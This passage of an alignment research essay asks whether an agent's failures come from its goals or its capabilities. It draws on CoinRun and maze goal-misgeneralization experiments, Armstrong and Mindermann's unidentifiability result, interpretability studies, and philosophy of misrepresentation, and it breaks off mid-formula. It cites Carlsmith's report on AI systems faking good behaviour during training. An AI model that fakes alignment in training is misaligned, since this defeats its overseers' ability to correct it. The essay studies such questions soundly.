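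One of their environments is a grid scattered with deadly lava. The agent has to collect a sword and a shield before it approaches a monster, and it can't drop either item. Some of the generator's targets are never possible, such as a grid with no agent in it. Others were possible earlier but no longer are, such as a state without the sword after the agent has picked it up. In Skipper, one of the planners they tested, about 3% of the generated targets were never possible and about 5% were no longer reachable. An agent that overestimates its chances of reaching such a target may build a plan around it.

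Zhao and colleagues added an evaluator that estimates how many steps the agent needs to reach each target. Training moves its estimate for each state towards one plus its estimate for the next state. The value is zero when the agent reaches the target and infinity when the episode ends without success, so estimates for impossible targets keep growing. The training examples included targets from the generator and states from other episodes, because an evaluator trained only on states the agent went on to reach would learn little about impossible targets.

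Skipper trained on 50 grids, with and without the evaluator, and was tested on 80 new ones. With the evaluator, it chose unreachable targets much less often and succeeded more often on the new grids. The evaluator also helped LEAP, a planner that builds a single sequence of intermediate targets, in which one unreachable target can make the whole plan fail.

This work is also part of *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, the thesis that predicts better estimates will reduce both kinds of failure. If that is right, a single faulty component can cause both, and repairing it can reduce both. This is compatible with Ngo and colleagues' example, in which a better transition model made a separate fault in the reward model more harmful.

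The experiments support the thesis's argument only indirectly, because they measured errors in the estimates, how often the agents chose unreachable targets and how well they performed, but did not count the two kinds of failure separately. The argument also depends on treating intermediate targets as goals. When an agent holding the sword tries to reach a state in which it doesn't have the sword, its final goal may still be to defeat the monster. Someone who reserves "goal" for the final goal would call this bad planning, and therefore a capability failure.

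### Clean and messy goal-directedness

Most of the agents in this debate have no built-in planner, so their structure depends on what training produced. Joe Carlsmith describes two possibilities in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, part of a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training. A cleanly goal-directed system has a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine", which includes its model of the world and its reasoning ability. Training could redirect the engine by changing the contents of the slot, without altering the engine itself. In a messy system, goal-directed behaviour comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that different situations activate, so it is hard to tell which parts are goals and which are beliefs or capabilities.

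Carlsmith considers it "a very open question" how far the internals of AI systems will match the clean picture. He describes a spectrum, with humans probably somewhere in the middle. People can work out how to do an unfamiliar task on request, which suggests they have a general reasoning engine. But they also take a cookie when they walk past the jar, even if they hadn't wanted one until then.

In Carlsmith's main example, two people of similar intelligence and stamina apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob is a compassionate animal rights advocate who plans to donate his wages to animal welfare. Fred doesn't care about animals and loves doing the farm's tasks efficiently. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob will handle the animals more gently and be distracted by horror. Bob's compassion affects both what he wants and how well he can work, so removing it would also change his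 performance. Carlsmith adds that AI systems could be different, and that many people, such as spies in governments they despise, work well for purely instrumental reasons.

An agent like Bob would lack a separable objective, because giving it a new goal would also mean changing many of its habits and patterns of attention. It might still be predictable from its goals, and its goal failures might even have a characteristic cause. Carlsmith expects that having to adapt to many environments favours explicit reasoning about how to achieve a goal, while having to act quickly in a narrow range of environments favours local rules. A bond trader with the right instincts may outperform one who reasons through every trade, though the same instincts would fail in another market. Game-playing agents such as CoinRun's train on a single game, where local rules may be enough.

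## Why behaviour alone does not fix the division, and whether internals do

The CoinRun agent runs past the coin to the right-hand end of the level. To explain this, we have to infer both what the agent pursues and how well it pursues it from the same moves. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an agent's behaviour alone cannot determine both.

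### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about people. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers try to infer a person's reward function from their behaviour, usually by assuming that the person acts optimally apart from random errors. But people also make systematic mistakes, so the method needs some account of how people choose actions given what they want.

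Armstrong and Mindermann call this the planner, *p*. It takes in a reward function *R* and returns a policy π, and it includes all of a person's skills, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy if *p*(*R*) = π. To make the problem as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation would add nothing.

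Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π. Since this planner is consistent with every reward function, knowing the policy doesn't rule any of them out.

Less peculiar planners can also disagree about the goal. All three of these pairs are compatible with the CoinRun agent's policy:

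| Reading | Goal | Planner | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent runner | The right-hand end | Finds a good route to any target | Goal failure |
| Mistaken coin-seeker | The coin | Finds a good route, but always assumes the coin is at the right-hand end | Capability failure |
| Rule-follower | None | Ignores its reward function and always returns "run right and avoid hazards" | Neither clearly fits |

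The three readings predict the same moves, so choosing between them matters for knowing the agent's goal but not for predicting its behaviour. In a later post, *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong says he ascribes preferences to people because he wants to find out what they prefer, so that someone could satisfy those preferences.

More experiments help only if the observer makes assumptions about the agent's competence. Arghal and colleagues list conditions under which behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal. The observer must see everything and be able to design new environments, and the agent must pursue its goal optimally and generalise perfectly. Without optimality and perfect generalisation, the observer can explain any surprising result by assuming a different planner instead of a different goal.

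### Why the simplest explanation isn't enough

Scientists often prefer the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. This standard doesn't pick out the competent runner, even though the mistaken coin-seeker might look needlessly complicated because its planner needs an extra clause about where coins are.

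The trouble comes from what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs, which they build directly from the policy. One is the rule-follower. Another has a reward function that gives 1 for the policy's action and 0 for any other, and a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. In a third, the reward function gives −1 for the policy's action and 0 for any other, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

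Suppose the shortest program for the CoinRun policy is 10,000 bits long and another 50 bits turn it into a degenerate pair, which then needs at most 10,050 bits. A sensible pair can't be much shorter, because running its planner on its reward function produces the policy. If the instruction to do this takes 20 bits, a pair shorter than 9,980 bits would give a program for the policy shorter than 10,000 bits, which contradicts the assumption. So no compatible pair can be more than 70 bits shorter than the degenerate one. The exact margin depends on the programming language, and the argument excludes languages contrived to make one particular pair short.

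Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a person would be much longer than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify the strength of every bias, for example that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is less convincing for a game-playing agent, because the shortest program for the CoinRun policy might itself consist of a route-finder and a target. A sensible account would then be about as short as any other.

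Even then, simplicity would not distinguish that pair from one with both parts reversed, an agent that wants to stay away from the right-hand end but always does what is worst for its goal. Reversing both the goal and how the agent acts on it gives the same policy, with a description of nearly the same length. Armstrong and Mindermann found that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

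To choose between the pairs, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the goal or the planner that observation alone can't supply. For example, assuming that an agent's actions usually serve its goal would rule out the mirror image. The assumption that an agent able to see and dodge enemies can also see a coin in plain view would count against the mistaken coin-seeker. Armstrong and Mindermann think people must share many such assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Langosco and colleagues also make such assumptions in the lists of goals and devices they use to classify failures.

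Assuming too much competence also causes errors. *Goal-directedness*, an online post about explaining agents' behaviour, gives the example of a wasp caught in a trap baited with sugar water. If an observer assumes the wasp is pursuing its goal well, "it wanted to be in the trap" fits better than "it wanted sugar". On the same assumption, a chess program that loses more often than it wins seems to be trying to lose. The post proposes adding limits on the agent's reasoning, knowledge and beliefs to the explanation. These limits explain the wasp sensibly, but they also make it possible again to explain behaviour as that of a coin-seeker that is wrong about where coins are.

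### Two world models behind the same behaviour

Even an observer who assumes an agent is competent may be unable to predict what it will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) considered an agent that maximises a known measure of success according to its own model of the world. They assumed the model was right about the effects of every decision in the training environment, and asked what an observer of that environment could predict about the agent's choices in a new one.

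Their example is a medical assistant that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Patients belong to five equally common types, which nobody can observe directly. A patient's blood pressure is at level 0 or 1 and may affect whether a treatment works.

| Patient type | Blood pressure | Does A work? | Does B work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | Level 0 | No | Yes |
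| 3 | Level 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | Level 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Level 0 | No | No |

In training, A works for two types and B for three. Suppose the patients also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, but the training data contain no information about how types 2, 3 and 5 respond at that level. In one world model that fits the data, B would now work for four types and A for one. In another that fits equally well, A would work for four types and B for two. The assistant will prescribe B if it has learned the first model and A if it has learned the second.

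The observer can only set bounds on B's advantage over A. The advantage is lowest, at 2/5 − 4/5 = −0.4, if A works for all three of the uncertain types and B works for none. It is highest, at 5/5 − 1/5 = 0.8, if B works for all three and A works for none. The range includes both positive and negative values, so the observer can't rule out either treatment as the better one.

Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for when an observer can use training behaviour to rule out at least one decision in new circumstances. The condition is easier to meet when those circumstances were common in training, and data from several environments narrow the bounds. But if the observer knows only that something about a variable has changed, they can't rule out any decision, however much training behaviour is on record.

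They also consider an assistant whose proxy goal is its own notion of health, which counts a patient as healthy at least 90% of the time when the intended medical measure does. Their bounds on B's advantage, as the assistant would judge it, then widen to −0.64 and 0.82. If nothing connects the two notions of health, the range is −1 to 1, and the training behaviour provides no information about that advantage.

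If B is better for patients on the second drug, an assistant that prescribes A might have the wrong goal, or it might have the right goal and a false belief about an untested combination. It could behave identically in training in both cases.

### What looking inside can add

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which behaviour fits two explanations and internals determine which is right. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only one hand could beat. Bob has been betting as if he has that hand, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will.

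Alice makes the same move either way, but the algorithms behind it differ. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Someone who could read Alice's algorithm could tell whether she wanted to win or lose, provided its variables meant what their names suggested.

A neural network's variables are not labelled as goals or beliefs. Suppose a researcher finds a pattern of activations in the CoinRun network that always points to the right-hand end and steers the agent there. The pattern could be the target of an agent that competently runs to the right, or the belief of an agent that seeks the coin but is mistaken about where it is. Editing the pattern would redirect the agent in both cases, so the edit would not show which description is correct.

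The researcher would have to find out what else the pattern does. If it were a belief about the coin, other parts of the network might also use it, for example to predict when a reward will arrive. A separate variable might set the agent to seek coins rather than something else, such as enemies. The rule-follower would have no target to edit, only links between what it sees and what it does. These tests could narrow down the interpretations, but only if the network were organised clearly enough for "belief" and "target" to mean different things.

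*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much internal access can add to input-output testing. It compared a small network containing loops with a chain in which signals travel only forwards. The two had exactly the same output probabilities for any input, so no number of input-output trials could distinguish them. Recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials. In another network, recording the accessible units left some properties undetermined, however long the recording lasted, but setting one hidden unit to a chosen value determined them.

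He and colleagues also trained 30 networks to report whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 were perfectly accurate. The smallest group of units that reliably carried the answer was two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Internal experiments can therefore show which of several equivalent programs a network is running, at least for questions as precise as these.

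Experiments on a much larger network come closer to separating goal from competence. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied a language model with 32 billion parameters as it wrote programs with two to four listed sub-tasks, such as checking a list for palindromes. Attention heads bring information from earlier in a text to the current position, and the outputs of 122 of them encoded the next sub-task. When the researchers copied these outputs from the model as it wrote Python into the model as it wrote C++, it implemented the copied sub-task in C++ in up to 96% of cases, counting partial implementations. The edit changed what the model did without removing its ability to write C++.

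Sen Sharma and colleagues found that the model repeatedly reread the task description and compared it with the code written so far, rather than maintaining this state throughout its work. They say that the encoding is a goal on accounts that require only explicit content whenever the goal guides behaviour, but not on accounts that require one continuously maintained state. The sub-tasks came from the prompt. If the CoinRun agent has a goal, it came from training, and the network may not store it in a similar form.

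### Many explanations of one network

Full access to a network does not guarantee a single explanation of how it works. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The search found 85 sub-networks that each did the task perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each sub-network could be consistently interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways.

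They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each might be running. They found 159 placements in which editing the units had exactly the effects the algorithm predicted, with at least one for each algorithm. Preferring simple explanations did not single out one of them. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer explanations, so the problem may be less severe in networks that have to use their units efficiently.

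Some of this variety is harmless, because explanations at different levels of detail can all be true. A network is even a trivial interpretation of itself under the definition in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026). But Méloux and colleagues counted explanations at a single level of detail, and most were incompatible with one another.

The rule for reading variables from activations also matters. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), under mild conditions a researcher who allows arbitrarily complicated rules can match any algorithm, including a coin-seeking one, perfectly to any network. The paper's experiments produced nearly perfect matches even for networks with random weights.

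Many researchers therefore allow only linear rules, which read a variable from a weighted sum of activations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no large pretrained language model is known to have needed a non-linear rule for a causal variable, although small networks trained to repeat sequences did. The restriction is an assumption about how networks store information, and it narrows the possible interpretations much as a normative assumption about a planner does.

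The claim that a network has a division between goals and capabilities can hold despite this ambiguity, because it does not require a unique explanation. Researchers might disagree about which units store an agent's target and still agree that a certain edit redirects the agent to many different places without harming its skills.

### Three arguments against objective measurement

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from internals. In their view, a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

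Their argument from granularity has three premises. The first is that anyone who ascribes a goal has to specify it as a list of conditions that the desired state meets. The second is that someone can always add a condition. For example, a mouse running towards cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or cheese right now. The third is that separating such goals in general requires precise definitions, which are impractical outside toy examples. They conclude that the mouse's goal depends partly on how the observer describes it.

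Experiments can rule out some of these descriptions, for instance by replacing the cheese with another piece, but no finite set of tests rules out every refinement. This argument weakens the division between goal and competence less. An observer might not know whether the CoinRun agent's goal is to reach the right-hand end or to reach it within a minute, but could still tell that the agent isn't pursuing the coin and that one internal variable sets its destination.

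The argument from multiple realisability is an objection to identifying goals from internal measurements. Its first premise is that two systems can have the same goal but implement it in radically different ways, and that even one system may contain several implementations. Its second premise is that a probe learns to recognise a goal from the internal states of example systems, so those states must have something in common. If they don't, a probe based only on internal states can't recognise the goal in general.

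This is a strong objection to a universal goal detector, but researchers can still study one network at a time. Two agents might store their targets in unrelated patterns of activation, so a probe trained on the first would be useless on the second. Each could still have a variable that redirects the agent when someone edits it, because this depends on the variable's effect and agents with different internals can share that effect.

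The argument from externalism holds that an agent can be directed towards a goal without fully representing it. A mouse may be searching for cheese but aware only of searching for something yellow, and an astronaut heading for the Evening Star is on her way to Venus whether or not she knows it. On this view, the environment helps to determine what the goal is, so someone who examines only the internals could miss part of it.

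This argument affects the label "goal failure" because whether the mouse's goal was ever "cheese" depends on how the observer connects the mouse's internal state to the world. That state might stay the same when the mouse moves from a maze where only cheese is yellow to one with yellow toys. But the argument doesn't prevent a researcher from examining the mouse's internals to find out whether the state is separate from its ability to run mazes.

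Rajcic and Søgaard add that there may be no representation of a goal to find. They cite El-Gaby and colleagues, who found that brain cells in mice tracked progress through a task. But tracking progress doesn't exclude having a goal, and Sen Sharma and colleagues found signs of both in their language model. When they transplanted information about which sub-tasks were finished, the model skipped ahead to the predicted sub-task in about 57% of cases, compared with about 3% when they used randomly chosen attention heads.

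### The experiment on network weights

To support their case, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 linear neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks. Each task was to separate two clouds of random points, and the clouds' centres and spreads differed between the tasks. They then trained probes to tell from a network's raw weights (the strengths of its connections) which task it had learned. Both linear and non-linear probes performed at chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded in networks.

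The result is weak evidence about goals in agents. The two "goals" were two functions for sorting points into two groups. A network that sorts points doesn't take actions or have skills that it could use for a different goal, so it has no separable objective that a probe could have missed.

Raw weights are also a poor place to look, because equivalent networks can have very different weights. A tiny network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another turns an input of 1 into 6 with weights 2 and 3, but also with 1 and 6, or −2 and −3. If half the networks trained on a task had weights 2 and 3 and the other half had −2 and −3, the average of each weight would be zero. That average would give a linear probe no information about the function, while a probe that multiplied the two weights would recover it. In larger networks, swapping hidden units along with their connections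 also leaves the function unchanged.

The weights determine everything the network does, so they must contain the relevant information whenever the two tasks produce different functions. A researcher could run each network on points from both tasks and see which task's points it classified correctly. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the limitations of their probes might explain the result, but they consider the failure of both types of probe evidence of a deeper cause. The experiment suggests that researchers should not expect a simple goal detector to work on the raw weights of unfamiliar networks. In most work on goals inside agents, researchers read and edit activations while the network is running, which this experiment did not test.

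Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. For safety, they prefer to observe agents in realistic simulations, which can reveal harmful behaviour without anyone having to identify the agent's goal. However, simulations only provide more behavioural evidence. They might show that an agent will keep running past coins, but they can't distinguish the competent runner from the mistaken coin-seeker, because both would run past the same coins.

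## An agent that takes the wrong object for its goal

Langosco and colleagues count it as a goal failure when an agent "might not recognize the coin", although such an agent has failed at recognition. In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, so it had to find the line by appearance alone. They then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), not counting cases in which it had to cross the red line to get there.

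Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization if the agent was meant to collect lines and not gems. The rewards in training fitted "reach yellow things" just as well as "reach lines". If the designers did want lines, the result has two possible explanations. The agent's goal may be to reach yellow things, such as the gem, which would make this a goal failure. Or its goal may be to reach the line it trained on, and it mistook the gem for that line. This would be a capability failure for anyone who, like Shah and colleagues, counts perception as a capability.

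### What the agent could see

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated this result in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* by training more than 1,000 agents and testing them on over 10 million episodes. They first noticed that the original agent often couldn't see the objects. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it, so each square in the largest mazes is only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time.

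The missing lines can explain part of the 89%. Suppose that the two objects disappear independently, and that an agent with no preference goes to whichever it can see and picks at random if it sees both or neither. It would see only the gem in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of levels. It would see both or neither in another 50%, and reach the gem first in half of those. This agent would appear to prefer gems because it would reach them first in 40% + 25% = 65% of levels, but that is still well below the actual 89%.

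Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler maze of 5 by 5 squares with no dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. They redrew the lines and gems in matching pure colours, and touching either object ended the episode. Training an agent now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train 100 agents, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the network's initial connections and the mazes it trains on.

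Each agent played 1,000 new levels in each test. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured competence by the average number of steps to reach an object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. They measured preference by how often the agent reached a given object first. Agents heading for a yellow line accidentally stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so the researchers counted reaching an object first in 80% of levels as a full preference for it.

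These measures distinguish an agent that goes straight to the gem from one that reaches it by accident. They can't show why an agent goes straight there, because one that mistakes the gem for a line can be just as quick as one whose goal is yellow things.

### Red, green and blue

The first agent trained in the simpler maze also preferred the yellow gem to the red line, and so did most of the next 100. Ramanauskas and Şimşek then replaced the red line with a green one. Most agents remained competent, but many now preferred the line, while others still went to the gem. With a blue line, some agents lost competence.

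A general preference for colour over shape would not explain the change, since neither red nor green is yellow. Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked for the explanation in how the agent receives colour. Its input is three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue light. Pure yellow has the maximum value in the red and green channels and zero in the blue. An agent can therefore find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and all three methods earn the same reward.

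In later tests the background was plain black, which makes it easy to work out what each channel shows:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible | Invisible |
| Blue line | Invisible | Invisible | Visible |

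An agent that relied only on the green channel would see the gem but not the red line. If the line were green, the agent would see two equally bright objects that differed only in shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents relying on the green channel preferred the green line, and that agents relying on the red channel went to the gem because they could not see the green line.

If they are right, many of the agents that went to the gem did so because it was the only object they could detect, not because they were choosing colour over shape. Agents that could detect both objects tended to choose the line. This behaviour fits an agent that wants lines and overlooks some of them, but it also fits one that wants anything bright in the green channel and likes long thin things best.

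The colours in the original background textures were unevenly spread across the channels, which may be why the red and green lines gave such different results at first. The results for the two lines were much more alike on black backgrounds. On grey backgrounds, where every line is visible in all three channels, the difference disappeared, but the agents lost much more of their competence.

### Same training, different choices

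Ramanauskas and Şimşek gave the agents trained on black backgrounds a choice between a red line and a green line. About as many agents preferred red as green. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. The agents differed only in their random seed, so retraining one with a different seed could reverse its choice.

Agents that preferred the green line to the red line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as they would if they had trouble seeing red. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56), a correlation of about 0.75. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a stronger relationship.

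One exception, Agent-8894, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem. An agent that could see only green would have chosen the gem over the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think Agent-8894 may have learned the shape of the line and also had a weaker preference for green. "It wants lines" describes this agent better than it describes most of the others.

They found more exceptions among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels. Two agents didn't prefer the white line to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel. One would naturally say they mistook yellow for white, since the colours are identical without blue. Only Agent-439 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when each line was visible in only one channel.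 Changing the colours therefore produced what looks like a goal failure in Agent-439 and a capability failure in Agent-2875.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. The line appeared only in the red channel, so the agents had no choice of channel, and the researchers expected them to generalise correctly. But when the agents were offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each. In the red channel, the yellow line looks exactly like the line from training, so an agent that had learned the line's shape should have gone to it. There is no explanation yet for why about half pursued the gem.

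In other tests, these agents touched blue and green lines less often than they would have touched an invisible object by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents may have mistaken those lines for walls. Yellow contains green, so some agents may have avoided the yellow line for the same reason. That would be an error of recognition, although an agent that went to the gem would look as if it were pursuing red things.

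Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that their maze may have been too simple for agents to learn anything general. They expect more complex agents to show real preferences between colour and shape.

### Flies and lead pellets

Philosophers have long argued about a similar case. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies, but it also snaps at lead pellets. The frog may want flies and mistake the pellet for one, or it may want small, dark, moving things and succeed in catching one.

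The simplest theory of what a brain signal represents is that it represents whatever causes it, but this would make mistakes impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. If her belief is about whatever causes it, she believes there is "a cat or a small fox", and her belief is true. This is called the disjunction problem, a name that the encyclopedia's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces to a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor. On the same theory, a pattern of activations that responded to both yellow objects in the maze would represent "yellow line or yellow gem", and the agent could never mistake one for the other.

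Many philosophers appeal to biological function to explain how a signal can be mistaken. A heart's function is to pump blood, even when it fails to do so. If the function of the frog's signal is to respond to flies, it malfunctions when it responds to a pellet. These philosophers usually take the function to be whatever natural selection favoured, but they disagree about what that was.

Ruth Millikan argues that a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake, because in the past this response could do its job of feeding the frog only when food was present. Karen Neander argues that the frog's signal represents what its visual system was selected to respond to. A frog can't see whether something is nutritious, so selection can't have favoured eyes that respond to nutrition. On her account, the signal represents something small, dark and moving. The pellet fits that description, so snapping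 at it isn't a mistake, but a brain-damaged frog that tried to catch an experimenter's hand would be making one.

Fred Dretske discussed ocean bacteria whose internal magnets guide them down to sediment without oxygen. A bar magnet can steer them upwards, where oxygen kills them. They have been misled if their magnets' function is to indicate the sediment, but not if it is to indicate magnetic north. Selection favoured magnets that indicated both. Dretske proposed in 1986 that a creature represents the more distant thing, here the sediment, only if it can learn new ways of detecting it. By that standard, a frog with one fixed way of detecting flies doesn't definitely represent flies.

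Fodor thought selection could not settle what a frog is aiming at when it snaps at a fly. If the flies in a pond are the only small, dark, moving things there, snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things are equally good for the frog. In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor calls it a "bold speculation" that the target of a frog's snap is whatever its behaviour was selected for catching. Another philosopher, Bergman, accepts that there is no exact answer for the frog. He compares the case to a vague word and thinks this helps explain why philosophers still disagree about it.

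David Papineau once doubted that a creature without separate beliefs and desires could represent anything definite, though he later changed his mind. His earlier view matters here because saying that the maze agent wants the line but thinks the gem is one attributes both a desire and a belief to it. If nothing in the network corresponds to the two separately, there may be no fact about whether the desire or the belief is at fault.

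### What training rewarded

For a neural network, training could take the place of natural selection. *misrepresentation as a barrier for interp part i*, an online dialogue, suggests that a pattern of activations represents horses if training optimised it to respond to horses, even if it sometimes responds to a cow at night. Researchers would then need to study both when the pattern is active and how training shaped it.

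The philosophers' accounts of the frog can be extended to a maze agent that relies on the green channel:

| Account | The frog snaps at a pellet | The agent goes to the yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | It mistakes the pellet for food | It mistakes the gem for the object that brought reward |
| Neander | It correctly detects something small, dark and moving | It correctly detects something bright in the green channel |
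| Dretske (1986) | Unclear, unless it can learn new ways to detect flies | Unclear, at least once its connections are fixed |
| Fodor | Selection can't settle it | Training can't settle it |

If perception counts as a capability, the agent has a capability failure on Millikan's account and a goal failure on Neander's. Millikan and Neander could agree about every connection in the network and still classify the failure differently.

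Fodor's objection applies more strongly to the agent than to the frog. Some small dark things in a real pond aren't flies, but the only rewarded object in the training mazes was always both yellow and a line. If the experimenters had instead rewarded the agent for reaching any yellow object, they would have given it the same rewards in the same mazes and, with the same random seed, produced the same network.

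One commenter on the dialogue pointed out that if nobody's ancestors ever saw a cow at night, past selection can't have acted against responding to one. The maze agent likewise never met a gem in training. The commenter suggested instead that a response is a malfunction if future selection is going to remove it. Another commenter doubted that training puts pressure on any particular part of a network, because many imprecise detectors can together recognise objects perfectly.

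If functions depend on history, we also could not tell by examining the present network whether an agent is mistaken or has another goal. Philosophers discuss an imaginary "Swampman", an exact replica of a person that forms by accident. On the standard theories of function, his brain states represent nothing because they have no history of selection. Similarly, if a random number generator happened to produce the maze agent's exact connections, the network would go to gems in the same way, but on Millikan's theory we could not call this a mistake.

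One way to avoid this is to distinguish an agent's goal from the function of its behaviour, as *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) does for animals. Okasha's example is plankton that move up and down each day. Experiments with artificial light can show that they follow the light level, but the behaviour probably evolved because of a benefit that goes with light, such as avoiding predators. In the same way, reward explains why the maze agent learned to approach certain objects, but experiments can separately investigate what it approaches now. Okasha thinks that if goals are objective at all, the best candidate for what makes them so is an inner representation of the goal that helps to cause the behaviour.

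### Tests that could separate the two readings

A simple first test would be to offer the agent a yellow line and a yellow gem together, so that the two objects differ only in shape. If the agent reached the line first about 80% of the time, it could tell them apart and preferred the line. An even split would mean that shape didn't affect its choice. A researcher could then train a probe to read shape from the network's activations. If the probe succeeded, the network would contain information about shape but might not use it, which would somewhat favour "it wants yellow things". If the probe failed, the agent might be unable to tell lines from gems, and it would be hard to distinguish "it wants yellow things" from "it mistakes gems for lines".

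A second test would make the line visible in a color channel that the agent uses. For an agent that relies on green, the researcher could replace the red line with a white one, which would be as bright as the gem in the green channel. If the agent switched from the gem to the line, it had probably overlooked the red line. If it still went to the gem, the line's poor visibility could no longer explain that choice.

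Even the switch would leave some doubt, because the network received the red channel but didn't use it. We could say that the agent can't see red or that red has no weight in its goal, and both statements would describe the same connections.

One commenter on *misrepresentation as a barrier for interp part i* proposed a test based on predictions. Someone who sees a cow at night has made a mistake if they confidently expect a torch to reveal a horse, but not if they expect either a horse or a cow. The maze agent also makes a kind of prediction, because its training method uses a "critic" that estimates future reward. If the critic's estimate rose as the agent approached a gem that brought no reward, the estimate would be wrong.

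However, the critic's estimates may not match what guides the agent's actions. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level and that a visible coin did not discernibly change them. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall. A wrong estimate would also fit both readings of the gem experiment. Yellow things had always brought reward in training, so an agent that wanted yellow things could expect a reward from the gem just as much as an agent that mistook the gem for a line.

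Observing more choices between objects may not settle the question either. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu that like seeing red and climb a hill every morning to find it. The trait evolved only because the climb keeps them away from predators in the valley. If someone planted a red flag among the predators, the kimu would walk towards it. Pietroski concludes that they seek red. On Millikan's theory, the signal that guides them represents a place with fewer predators, so they have made a fatal mistake. Both accounts fit this behavior. Consistent choices, like those of the agents in Brown and Young's 2026 maze study, don't settle the question either, because an agent can make the same mistake every time.

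Psychologists can test whether an animal acts to get a particular outcome. In Anthony Dickinson's version, which Okasha describes, a rat learns to press a lever for a reward, and the experimenter then uses conditioning to make the reward unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, its behaviour is a habit. To run a similar test on the maze agent, a researcher would make yellow lines unattractive to it and then see whether it still went to gems. But an agent with fixed connections can't learn that lines have lost their value. Retraining could teach it to avoid them, but might also change how it recognises them, so its response to gems afterwards would be poor evidence of its original goal.

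## Goals defined over features that perception distorts

A maze agent that goes to the gem may have the goal of reaching gems, or it may have the goal of reaching lines and misidentify the gem as a line. A simple formula shows how both explanations can fit every choice an agent makes, and what other evidence could distinguish them.

Suppose that objects have two features, the number of coins and the number of gems they contain. A coin is then x = (1, 0) and a gem is x = (0, 1). The agent's perception turns an object x into a percept Px, where P is a matrix, a table of numbers that converts one list of numbers into another. The agent values each perceived feature according to a list of weights, w:

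value to the agent = w · (Px)

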